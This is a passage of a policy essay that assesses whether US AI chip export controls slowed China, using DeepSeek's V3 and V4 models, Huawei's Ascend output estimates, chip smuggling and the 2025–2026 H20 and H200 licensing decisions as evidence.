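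This rebuts the claim that DeepSeek would have ignored efficiency if it could have bought H100s, but not the more modest claim that the controls made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency or choose different methods. Allen had just conceded part of that second claim. Thompson also disagreed with him about the American labs, writing in Stratechery that they hadn't spent much time on optimization because it was easier to keep buying better chips from Nvidia. That is too sweeping, since leading American labs had already trained models with 8-bit numbers, but it is plausible that they felt less pressure. The best test would be whether V3 was cheaper than expected from the industry's trend, but the available prices are too rough to tell.

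Allen objected that Zhang had not asked how much further along China would be without the controls. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI computing cluster in the world, had 200,000 H100s, nearly 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Before the controls, Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American companies and nearly as many highly cited papers, and they were spending nearly as much on data centers. Allen thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead if it had kept its access to chips.

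This is his best reply, because it shows what is missing from the argument that the controls helped China. DeepSeek may have learned to use 2,048 H800s very well, but it could have used the same methods on a larger number of H100s.

Allen's suggestion that China might be ahead is much less secure. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, and the leading language models were American then too. Allen also cited Liang's statement that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which he attributed to using H800s instead of H100s. The difference must have been smaller for V3, because communication would only have doubled the training time even if none of it had overlapped with computation, and DualPipe overlapped nearly all of it. If the controls held DeepSeek back a lot, it was probably by preventing it from running some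 experiments and training larger models, which is much harder to measure.

Allen concluded that without the controls, every additional chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. Nvidia had an estimated 90 percent of the market for AI chips and could not make enough of them. Larry Ellison, the cofounder of Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive at a dinner to take more of their money.

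That is a reason to keep the controls even if they did spur Chinese innovation, but it has no bearing on whether they did. It is also a weak reason for the period when DeepSeek could legally buy H800s. Allen himself reports that Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of products to China in the year starting at the end of October 2022. Some of those products were not AI chips, but Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s in enormous numbers, so the first rule cannot have freed many chips for American buyers.

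The reply is stronger when applied to later rules that did reduce sales, as long as chips remain scarce. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, the policy caps sales to China at half the equivalent American volume. At that cap, Chinese buyers would get a third of the chips sold in the two countries, and if Nvidia couldn't make more, Americans would go without those chips.

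### Evidence on an unrestricted China

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without chip controls, but some comparisons could approximate it. Researchers could compare Chinese labs that rented chips abroad with similar labs that couldn't. They could also compare DeepSeek with equally small labs outside China, to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of having little hardware. Records of Chinese companies' orders that Nvidia could not fill would show how many chips the controls had blocked.

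The research so far offers less direct evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted research papers from 2022 to 2025 on ways to save compute, such as shrinking models or running them on small devices. After October 2022, the number of Chinese papers rose relative to the number of American ones.

China's gain on the United States in efficiency papers could have come from the controls spurring efficiency research, but it could also have come from faster growth in Chinese AI research overall, because the comparison uses raw counts. Suppose China's efficiency papers went from 100 to 200 and America's from 100 to 150. China would gain 50 papers on the United States even if efficiency made up the same share of each country's AI research as before. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI output did grow sharply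 relative to America's. Their count also begins only three quarters before the controls, too late to tell whether the shift was already under way.

They also looked at how often developers copied software projects related to language models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. But they assigned countries by the time of day. If the times are in UTC, GitHub's standard time zone, the Chinese group includes people working ordinary hours in Europe. They describe their results as associations, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

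An older policy provides better causal evidence. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them, so the researchers could compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

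*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents research as a warning that export controls may backfire. In that research, companies that lost access to restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

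The study makes it more believable that a shortage can push companies to innovate, but it doesn't show that the companies ended up better off. Their imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, and patents and research budgets measure effort more than success. A company might spend heavily on research and still make a worse product than it could have made with the imported part. The two groups of goods also weren't chosen at random, since officials had considered each product's military use and whether other countries sold it.

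*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that has the same problem. The study found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation, and the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. A study of only thirty companies could easily miss real harm. The article's conclusion that the controls may have made the companies more competitive depends on a guess about how valuable the patents were.

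Changes in the rules may provide a better test. If a lack of chips holds Chinese labs back, their models should fall further behind when the rules tighten and catch up when they loosen. The January 2026 policy could show the effect of loosening, if enough chips reached China. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centers in other countries.

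Most forecasts since then suggest that the controls hurt. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the controls to reduce access to chips in the short term but also give Beijing a stronger incentive to develop its own. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) offers a reason to doubt that such a gap would last, since export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

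Even a wider gap would be hard to interpret. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that the gap could grow through 2027 because of both tighter access to Nvidia's chips and new efforts to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models.

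## The argument that chip controls were working, but late

In his CSIS report, Allen attributed DeepSeek's success with R1 "in large part" to the flawed first version of the chip controls, which the Commerce Department corrected after a year. He thought the corrected version would work, but only after a delay, because DeepSeek was still using chips it had bought under the old one.

### How Nvidia got around the first rule

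The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded the limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast chips in China if it slowed their interconnects. Government sources told Allen that officials had considered this possibility but expected Nvidia to take years, the usual time for developing a new AI chip. The officials assumed that Chinese buyers would have to settle for the V100, a 2017 chip, in the meantime.

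Nvidia could adapt its existing chips. Large chips often leave the factory with small defects, so Nvidia builds in spare parts and tiny electrical fuses. It can blow a fuse to switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip. According to Allen's industry sources, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections and sold them as A800s, with their processing power unchanged. Turning the H100 into the H800 took only minor redesign.

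Former officials told Allen that the government had recognized by December 2022 that its chip export rule was failing. The government did not act until October 2023, so Chinese companies had about ten more months to buy chips like the H800s used to train V3.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made much the same argument in the week after R1's release. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), he wrote that DeepSeek had been able to use chips very similar to the ones OpenAI used because of a flaw in the controls that Washington had since corrected.

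Limiting interconnect speed looks even less effective now. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a later model, calculates that each gigabyte per second of interconnect bandwidth is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second. Bandwidth beyond that ratio brings little benefit. The figure applies only to that model's design, but it shows that engineers can adapt to slow connections more easily than to a lack of processing power.

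The loophole may still explain less of DeepSeek's success than Allen thought. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s before any controls existed. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI estimated that V3's chips ran at 23 percent of their top speed. At the same percentage, 10,000 A100s could have done V3's 3 × 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks, compared with nearly eight for the real run.

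Training V3 on A100s would have been harder in practice. DeepSeek would have needed almost all of High-Flyer's A100s, leaving few for trading or experiments, and the A100 lacks hardware for the kind of 8-bit arithmetic that V3 used. A better rule in 2022 might have delayed V3 or made it worse, but probably would not have prevented it.

### Signs that the controls already hurt

Allen thought the controls were already hurting DeepSeek, and he cited Liang's July 2024 complaint about the chip ban as evidence. By then, selling the H800 to China had been illegal for nine months, so the complaint fits Allen's view that the corrected rule was working. But the head of almost any AI lab would like more chips, and we can't tell from the complaint how many DeepSeek had tried and failed to buy.

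Allen also attributed Liang's figure of two to four times as much computing power to the H800, but its slower connections alone can hardly explain a fourfold increase. The figure would make more sense if Liang was also counting less efficient training methods or poorer data, neither of which export controls directly cause.

Allen also cited DeepSeek's outages and its halt on new sign-ups after R1's release as evidence. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, while Allen blamed a lack of computing capacity. Both explanations could be true, because a common kind of attack floods a service with requests, which does the most harm when the service has little spare capacity. Halting sign-ups makes sense in either case, since it blocks attackers' fake accounts and limits demand from new customers.

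Even if Allen was right about capacity, the export controls may not have caused the shortage. Few companies keep enough idle chips to handle a surge of users as sudden as the one DeepSeek's app had. Allen's report mentions that OpenAI, whose chip purchases were not restricted by export controls, had to limit the use of its GPT-4.5 model because it didn't have enough chips.

DeepSeek could still legally buy the H20, a chip well suited to running trained models. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. DeepSeek soon reopened sign-ups, which suggested to Allen that it had bought or rented more computing capacity. If so, the shortage was fairly easy to fix and is weak evidence that the controls were working.

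### CSET's newsletter and Dohmen's testimony

The CSET newsletter of February 2025 rejected the simple claim that R1 proved the controls had failed. It said that judging how well the tightened controls worked would take time and new generations of chips.

The newsletter credited this last point to Allen, so the two centers did not reach it independently. It also said only that nobody could judge the controls yet, a weaker claim than the prediction in Allen's report two weeks later that their greatest effects were "still well ahead".

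Hanna Dohmen of CSET explained more fully why the effects might come late. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), she told the commission, which advises Congress, that China's most advanced models, including R1, were "largely relying on U.S.-made chips". (American companies design these chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.) Chinese companies had stockpiled some of the chips before the controls took effect. As they used up these stocks, she expected them to fall behind foreign rivals in both the number and the quality of their chips.

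In her written testimony, Dohmen said it was "too soon to judge" whether the controls would slow Chinese AI. Her forecast would hold only if more computing power kept producing better models and China remained unable to make enough good chips of its own. The second condition depended on controls on chipmaking equipment, which she thought were probably working better than the controls on chips, partly because the Netherlands and Japan had joined them. But Chinese manufacturers had stockpiled equipment as well, so those controls would also take effect late.

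She saw two ways the forecast could go wrong. Chinese labs might keep finding methods like DeepSeek's that reduce the need for chips. The controls were also helping Chinese chipmakers find customers. Chinese companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and foreign equipment, despite their government's wishes, but now they had to buy more at home, which gave domestic suppliers more money for research.

Dohmen expected the controls to do little to slow China's military. Most weapons use older chips that the rules don't cover, and the computer vision models used for surveillance need less computing power than language models. She thought the military could meet most of its other needs with a mix of legal, domestic and smuggled chips. The controls could therefore slow commercial AI and still fail at the military purpose that the Biden administration had also given for them.

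### Toner's case for keeping the controls

Toner told Goldman that it was an "open question" whether the controls were a wise strategy, but that it made no sense to "walk it back". "We've paid the price," she said. The controls had alerted China to the strategic importance of chips and given companies around the world a reason to avoid American components, because using them could bring a product under US export law.

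This can be a sound argument about the future, although it sounds like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose the controls cost 10 in total, 8 of it at the start, and bring benefits worth 6. Washington should not have started, because the total cost exceeds the benefits. But once it has spent the 8, which revoking the controls would not recover, keeping them costs only 2 more and still brings in 6. Someone can therefore regret adopting the controls and still oppose revoking them.

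The argument works only if most of the downside of the controls came at the beginning. That seems right for the first downside Toner named. China would be very unlikely to stop treating chips as strategic if Washington eased the controls, and Dohmen noted that China's push for self-sufficiency began before they were imposed.

The second cost continues for as long as the rules last, because they give foreign companies a reason to avoid American components. Nvidia also keeps losing sales while Chinese chipmakers gain customers. Toner did not estimate these continuing costs in the interview.

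Toner's argument also depends on future benefits. If the remaining benefit in the example were 1 instead of 6, Washington should stop, however much it had already spent. Toner named one benefit. Huawei could no longer use TSMC and had to rely on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer about two generations behind. But she didn't forecast how much this would slow Chinese AI. Her argument holds only if something like Allen's prediction is true, though she was less sure than he was that the controls had been wise.

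### When the effect was due

Unless someone specifies when the chip controls should take effect, no evidence can show that they have failed to do so. Defenders can take a Chinese lag as proof that the controls work, and explain away Chinese success by saying that stockpiles lasted longer than expected or that enforcement was weak.

Dohmen wrote that the stockpiles would last "the next few years" and said "the next couple of years" in her oral statement, which suggests 2027 or soon after. Ball thought the American lead could widen again as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, spread through data centers. Those chips had only begun to arrive when he wrote in January 2025.

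Allen wrote that China would feel the controls most as AI computing grew another tenfold, then a hundredfold and a thousandfold, but he gave no date. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth he took from Epoch AI, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, a hundredfold three years and a thousandfold four and a half. Some effect should therefore have been visible by the second half of 2026, and a much larger one by 2029.

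If the forecast was right, one would expect the following of DeepSeek:

- It would have to train new models on its old Nvidia chips or on weaker Chinese ones.
- Its new models would take longer to appear, and its training runs would grow more slowly than American ones.
- Its models would fall further behind the best American ones.

The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a Chinese lab that kept up for several years using only old or domestic chips. Success with smuggled or rented chips would show that the controls had gaps, but not what happens to a lab without good chips.

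Ball would have objected to judging the controls by DeepSeek's models. He thought the controls were meant to limit how widely China could use AI, since the economic and military benefits come from running models at scale. He thought they were never likely to stop one company from reaching a particular level of performance. By that standard, the trouble that Tencent and Alibaba reported in November 2026 matters more than anything DeepSeek released, and it supports the forecast.

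### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released V3.2, an improved version of V3, in 2025. Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, while V3 had come out seven months after V2. A shortage of chips could explain the longer wait, but so could a more ambitious project. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3.

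By the rule of thumb Epoch AI applied to V3, V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's. At the industry's earlier growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, training compute would have grown nearly eightfold in the sixteen months between the two models. DeepSeek's training runs therefore grew much more slowly than the industry's had, as Allen's forecast implied. The comparison is rough because the industry's growth may have slowed by 2026 and the estimate excludes V4's later training.

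But DeepSeek did not seem to be falling further behind. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimated from reasoning tests that it trailed the best models by three to six months. Allen had estimated the lag at about six months when R1 came out. DeepSeek had an interest in a flattering estimate, and its model did slightly worse on tasks that required acting over many steps, but a large new gap should still have been visible.

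One reason may be that DeepSeek got better chips. In November 2026, Will DePue examined the published weights of Chinese models for Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a new model with random-looking numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of these first numbers survive training, so DePue searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce them.

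V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H100. V4-Pro matched a Blackwell chip with 152 cores, and the smaller V4-Flash matched one with 148. The method correctly identified the chips used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies only the chip on which DeepSeek started each model. DeepSeek could have done the rest of the training on other chips, though it would have had little reason to switch.

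Unemployment Labs did not establish where the Blackwell chips were or whether DeepSeek broke the law. DeepSeek might have remotely used chips located in another country, a practice that the Commerce Department moved to stop that month.

If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwells, Dohmen's account of the delay was wrong in this case, because DeepSeek got newer chips before a shrinking stockpile could slow it down. V4 would then not be evidence of whether a lab without such chips would fall behind. Using Blackwells would suggest that DeepSeek still considered the best American chips worth getting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever engineering had made them unnecessary.

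The controls may still have limited how many chips DeepSeek could get. Unemployment Labs estimated that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, though it thought anything from 750 to 6,000 was possible. Even the highest figure is small compared with xAI's cluster of 200,000 H100s.

DeepSeek also kept reducing its need for computing power, as Dohmen had warned Chinese labs might. When handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token that V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes work on shrinking that memory further. These savings help a company with few chips serve more users. American labs can also copy the methods, as Allen pointed out, and apply them to far more chips.

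DeepSeek's next model, V5, could be a better test of the controls because the company reportedly plans to train it on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report that cited industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950.

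Liang has also told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. This is consistent with his 2024 complaint. Shan and Patel (2026) also wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and they expected it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

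Nobody has yet shown that Huawei's chips can handle every stage of training a model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, described a project that used 1,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips, but only for post-training, which follows the long pretraining stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training them, which is far more complex.

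If DeepSeek trains V5 entirely on Huawei chips and the model arrives late or falls well behind the best American models, Allen's forecast will look much better than it does now. If it keeps up with them, the controls will have failed at what Allen considered their most important task, keeping China from making a good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

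## Smuggling, Huawei and China's supply of AI chips

Allen worried more about China's supply of chips than about DeepSeek. In his CSIS report, he concluded that export controls could still help the United States stay ahead, but only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to the chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. He thought both would be "exceedingly difficult" and expected the controls to slow China at best.

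### Why Allen put hardware before secrets

Allen doubted that American labs could keep their methods secret. He thought there was strong evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek's early models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were. That evidence is weaker than he thought, since ChatGPT's answers were widespread online by then and a model could have learned the phrase from ordinary web pages. But people also leak secrets. Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some from OpenAI.

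Allen also did not expect the courts to help. When the American chipmaker Micron accused China's Fujian Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, Jinhua sued Micron for patent infringement in its home province, and the court there barred Micron from selling 26 products in China. In Allen's worst case, the AI industry would resemble drug development without patents. A typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion to develop and very little to copy, so few companies would pay for the research if rivals could copy the result immediately.

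Even a copied model needs chips to serve its users, so Allen thought advantage was shifting from secrets such as model weights toward "an asset that one controls", meaning data centers full of chips.

Chipmaking also depends on secrets, though, and two of Allen's examples of weak security involve ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML accused a former employee in China of stealing its data, and hackers attacked a university with close ties to the company. Still, building a working machine from stolen designs would be difficult. ASML's chief executive thought the ban on selling EUV machines to China would leave the country 10 to 15 years behind.

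### Smuggling and enforcement

Few people bothered to smuggle AI chips into China while the A800 and H800 could be sold there legally. Allen's industry sources told him that by early 2024 large operations were smuggling H100s. In mid-2024, reporters at The Information interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

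That totals at least $800 million. In later Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Allen put the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000. At those prices, $800 million would buy 13,000 to 32,000 chips, and a single $100 million deal would buy about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Smuggling on this scale could supply a good lab, but it involved far fewer chips than the million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China legally in 2024.

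Some smugglers who knew that inspectors were coming evaded detection by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other machines. Allen pointed out that Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped only 2 percent there. This gap is weak evidence of smuggling by itself, because many international companies pay through Singapore and take delivery elsewhere.

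The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. Two of the smugglers' deals would have been worth more than that. Chips are only one of hundreds of technologies the bureau oversees. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for violating export controls. Allen wanted more money and staff for the bureau and more help from the intelligence agencies, which had assisted with export controls during the Cold War. He thought strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement were the worst choice, because they had nearly all the drawbacks of a tough policy and none of the benefits.

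A more recent case may be much larger. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but nobody has established how many. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

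Chinese labs may not have needed smugglers to use banned chips. Every leading Chinese model, not just DeepSeek's V4, shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said in the article that the training may have happened in data centers outside China. If so, Allen's first condition was too narrow, because Chinese labs could have used the chips even if Washington had stopped all smuggling.

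### Allen's estimate of Huawei's supply

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in early 2025, combines two dies with high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits next to the processor. SMIC planned to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 at 7 nanometers, the most advanced level it had mastered. If it used them all for the 910C, a month's production would work out as follows:

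1. 50,000 wafers with 80 dies each make 4 million dies.
2. About 20 percent of the dies work fully, which leaves 800,000.
3. Two dies go into each chip, so these are enough for 400,000 chips.
4. About 75 percent of the chips survive packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory, which leaves 300,000.
5. Each chip has about 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference, so together they equal 180,000 H100s.

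Allen stopped at 400,000 chips and noted that packaging would reduce the number. The last two steps use percentages he gave elsewhere in the report.

Huawei also had a stockpile of more than 2 million Ascend dies, which TSMC had made for shell companies that passed them on in violation of the export controls. The dies were enough to make a million 910Cs, or 750,000 after losses in packaging. For inference, those 750,000 chips would match 450,000 H100s.

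| Source of dies | Working dies | 910Cs after packaging | H100 equivalents, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 20,000 wafers a month (early 2025) | 320,000 a month | 120,000 a month | 72,000 a month |
| SMIC, 50,000 wafers a month (planned) | 800,000 a month | 300,000 a month | 180,000 a month |
| SMIC, 50,000 wafers a month, 40 percent yield | 1.6 million a month | 600,000 a month | 360,000 a month |
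| TSMC stockpile | 2 million, once | 750,000, once | 450,000, once |

The SMIC rows are upper limits. Allen thought it unlikely that SMIC would devote all its 7-nanometer capacity to AI chips, because Huawei needed some of it for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment and SMIC had other customers. The last column also does not cover training. DeepSeek reportedly tested the Ascend chips and found them unattractive for training.

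### How solid the inputs were

Most of the inputs came from people Allen did not name.

| Input | Basis | Dispute or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 wafers a month | Anonymous sources | SMIC's public statements implied about 42,500 at the plant that makes 7-nanometer chips |
| 80 dies per wafer | Allen's estimate from the size of the die | None |
| 20 percent yield | Anonymous sources | The Financial Times reported about 40 percent |
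| 75 percent survive packaging | Anonymous industry sources | Described only the situation in early 2025 |
| Over 2 million TSMC dies | Anonymous government officials | A Taiwanese official confirmed that Huawei got chips, but not how many |
| 60 percent of an H100 | Reported tests by DeepSeek | Inference only |

Simple geometry supports the figure of 80 dies per wafer. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters and each die covers 666, so 106 would fit if no area were wasted. Rectangular dies leave gaps around the edge of a circular wafer, and a standard correction for this reduces the number to 80.

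The yield matters most, because doubling it doubles the output. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40 percent, citing two anonymous people. Allen's industry sources told him this was wrong, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted chips that worked but not at full performance.

Allen's figures for phone chips give some support to the lower estimate of 20 percent. He reported that 50 to 70 percent of the phone processors SMIC made for Huawei were usable. The AI die is about six times as large, so making one without defects is roughly like making six good phone processors in a row. At a 70 percent yield, the chance of that is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Real yields are usually higher than this calculation suggests because defects tend to cluster, so 20 percent is believable. By the same calculation, a 40 percent yield would require a phone chip yield of about 86 percent.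 But the phone figures had no named source either, so this comparison tests only whether Allen's numbers are consistent with each other.

The planned increase from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers depended on a gap in the equipment controls. SMIC had enough lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Washington had banned some of these tools only for particular buyers and uses. According to Allen's sources, two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought such tools by promising to make only older kinds of chips. They then sold the tools to SMIC, which also took equipment from a Huawei plant.

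Memory was another possible limit, but Allen's sources told him that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. News of a planned American ban had leaked in August 2024, four months before the ban took effect. Allen compared this to debating a surprise attack and then "attacking without the surprise".

### What Huawei produced

Reliable counts of Huawei's output are scarce, so the comparison relies on official estimates and plans. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to the hardware site 3DTested, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. US officials thought it could make "a few million".

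Allen had expected China to have millions of Ascend chips "within the next year or two". The plan for 600,000 is far below that and the 3.6 million that SMIC could make in a year if it used all its planned capacity for the 910C. His yield figure could still be right. At his yield and packaging losses, 600,000 finished chips would take about 8,300 wafers a month, a sixth of SMIC's planned capacity. SMIC may have used the rest for other products, or Huawei may have run short of memory.

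The TSMC stockpile was enough for about 750,000 finished chips, almost as many as Kessler's 200,000 and the planned 600,000 combined. Huawei could have met most of both years' targets with dies from Taiwan, so the targets are weak evidence of how well SMIC could manufacture AI chips.

Demand still exceeded supply in September 2026, as Huawei admitted when it brought forward the release dates of some future chips (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, but Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei now also uses memory of its own design, which should eventually make it less dependent on the stockpile.

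Even so, Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and a smaller domestic rival to dominate China's AI server market. Whether that violates Allen's second condition depends on what he meant by "viable". Huawei's chips were good enough to sell in China, where the government favored them, but remained unproven for training the best models.

### Allen's Senate testimony

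In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, Allen emphasized the quality of Huawei's chips and gave no figure for its output. SMIC had remained at 7 nanometers for years because it could not buy EUV machines, and Allen thought it might stay there for years more. He considered the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important that Washington had.

He also denied that export controls always speed up China's progress toward self-sufficiency. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars without any American controls on those industries. In chips, he thought the controls had helped and hindered Chinese companies at different times.

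By then, supporters of selling chips to China commonly argued that Nvidia could spend the revenue on research, and that Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia chips would invest less in replacing them. Allen replied that if the United States offered to sell China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted, China would buy them, copy the technology and go on building its own. He said no American policy would persuade China to give up its goal of replacing American chips.

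One of Allen's examples partly weakens his argument. The Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its production in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, and more than 800 people worked on the project full-time. YMTC feared future controls because the United States had used them against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen acknowledged that American policy had therefore influenced how hard Chinese companies tried to replace American technology. His stronger point was that easing the controls would not reverse this.

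### The H20 and H200 decisions

The H20, which the White House restricted in April 2025 and allowed again in July, mattered mainly for inference. In March, Allen had suggested that China could train models on the H100s and H800s it already had and run them on a large cluster of H20s or Ascends. By that reasoning, losing the H20 would have limited the number of people Chinese labs could serve more than the quality of their models.

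On December 8, six days after Allen's testimony, Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reported that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. According to 3DTested, the White House changed course because of the estimate that Huawei could soon make a few million chips. Allen had used a similar forecast to argue for stricter enforcement. If Huawei could make that many, blocking Nvidia would hurt China less, but Washington would also have more reason to slow Huawei down by restricting equipment.

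In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Meanwhile, Congress was considering limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this combination "mixed signals".

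Beijing then held up the sales. Wang and Delach, student analysts at CSET, described a debate among Chinese commentators over whether companies should buy H200s. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had American licenses but deliveries were still negligible. China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

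Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter China (published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, or the two people may have overestimated the stockpile.

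Technopolis News reported that Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, thought Beijing preferred to create demand for Chinese chips even though Nvidia's were better. Allen had told the Senate to expect this. American controls caused part of the chip shortages that Tencent and Alibaba reported in November, but the Chinese government was also keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

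That same week the Commerce Department issued its rule against remote access. It requires data centers to check whether customers have Chinese owners, and sellers now need licenses to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of the computing power they rent abroad. Unless Beijing lets in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, they will have to depend more on Huawei, which already can't make enough chips.

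## DeepSeek as a reason to race faster

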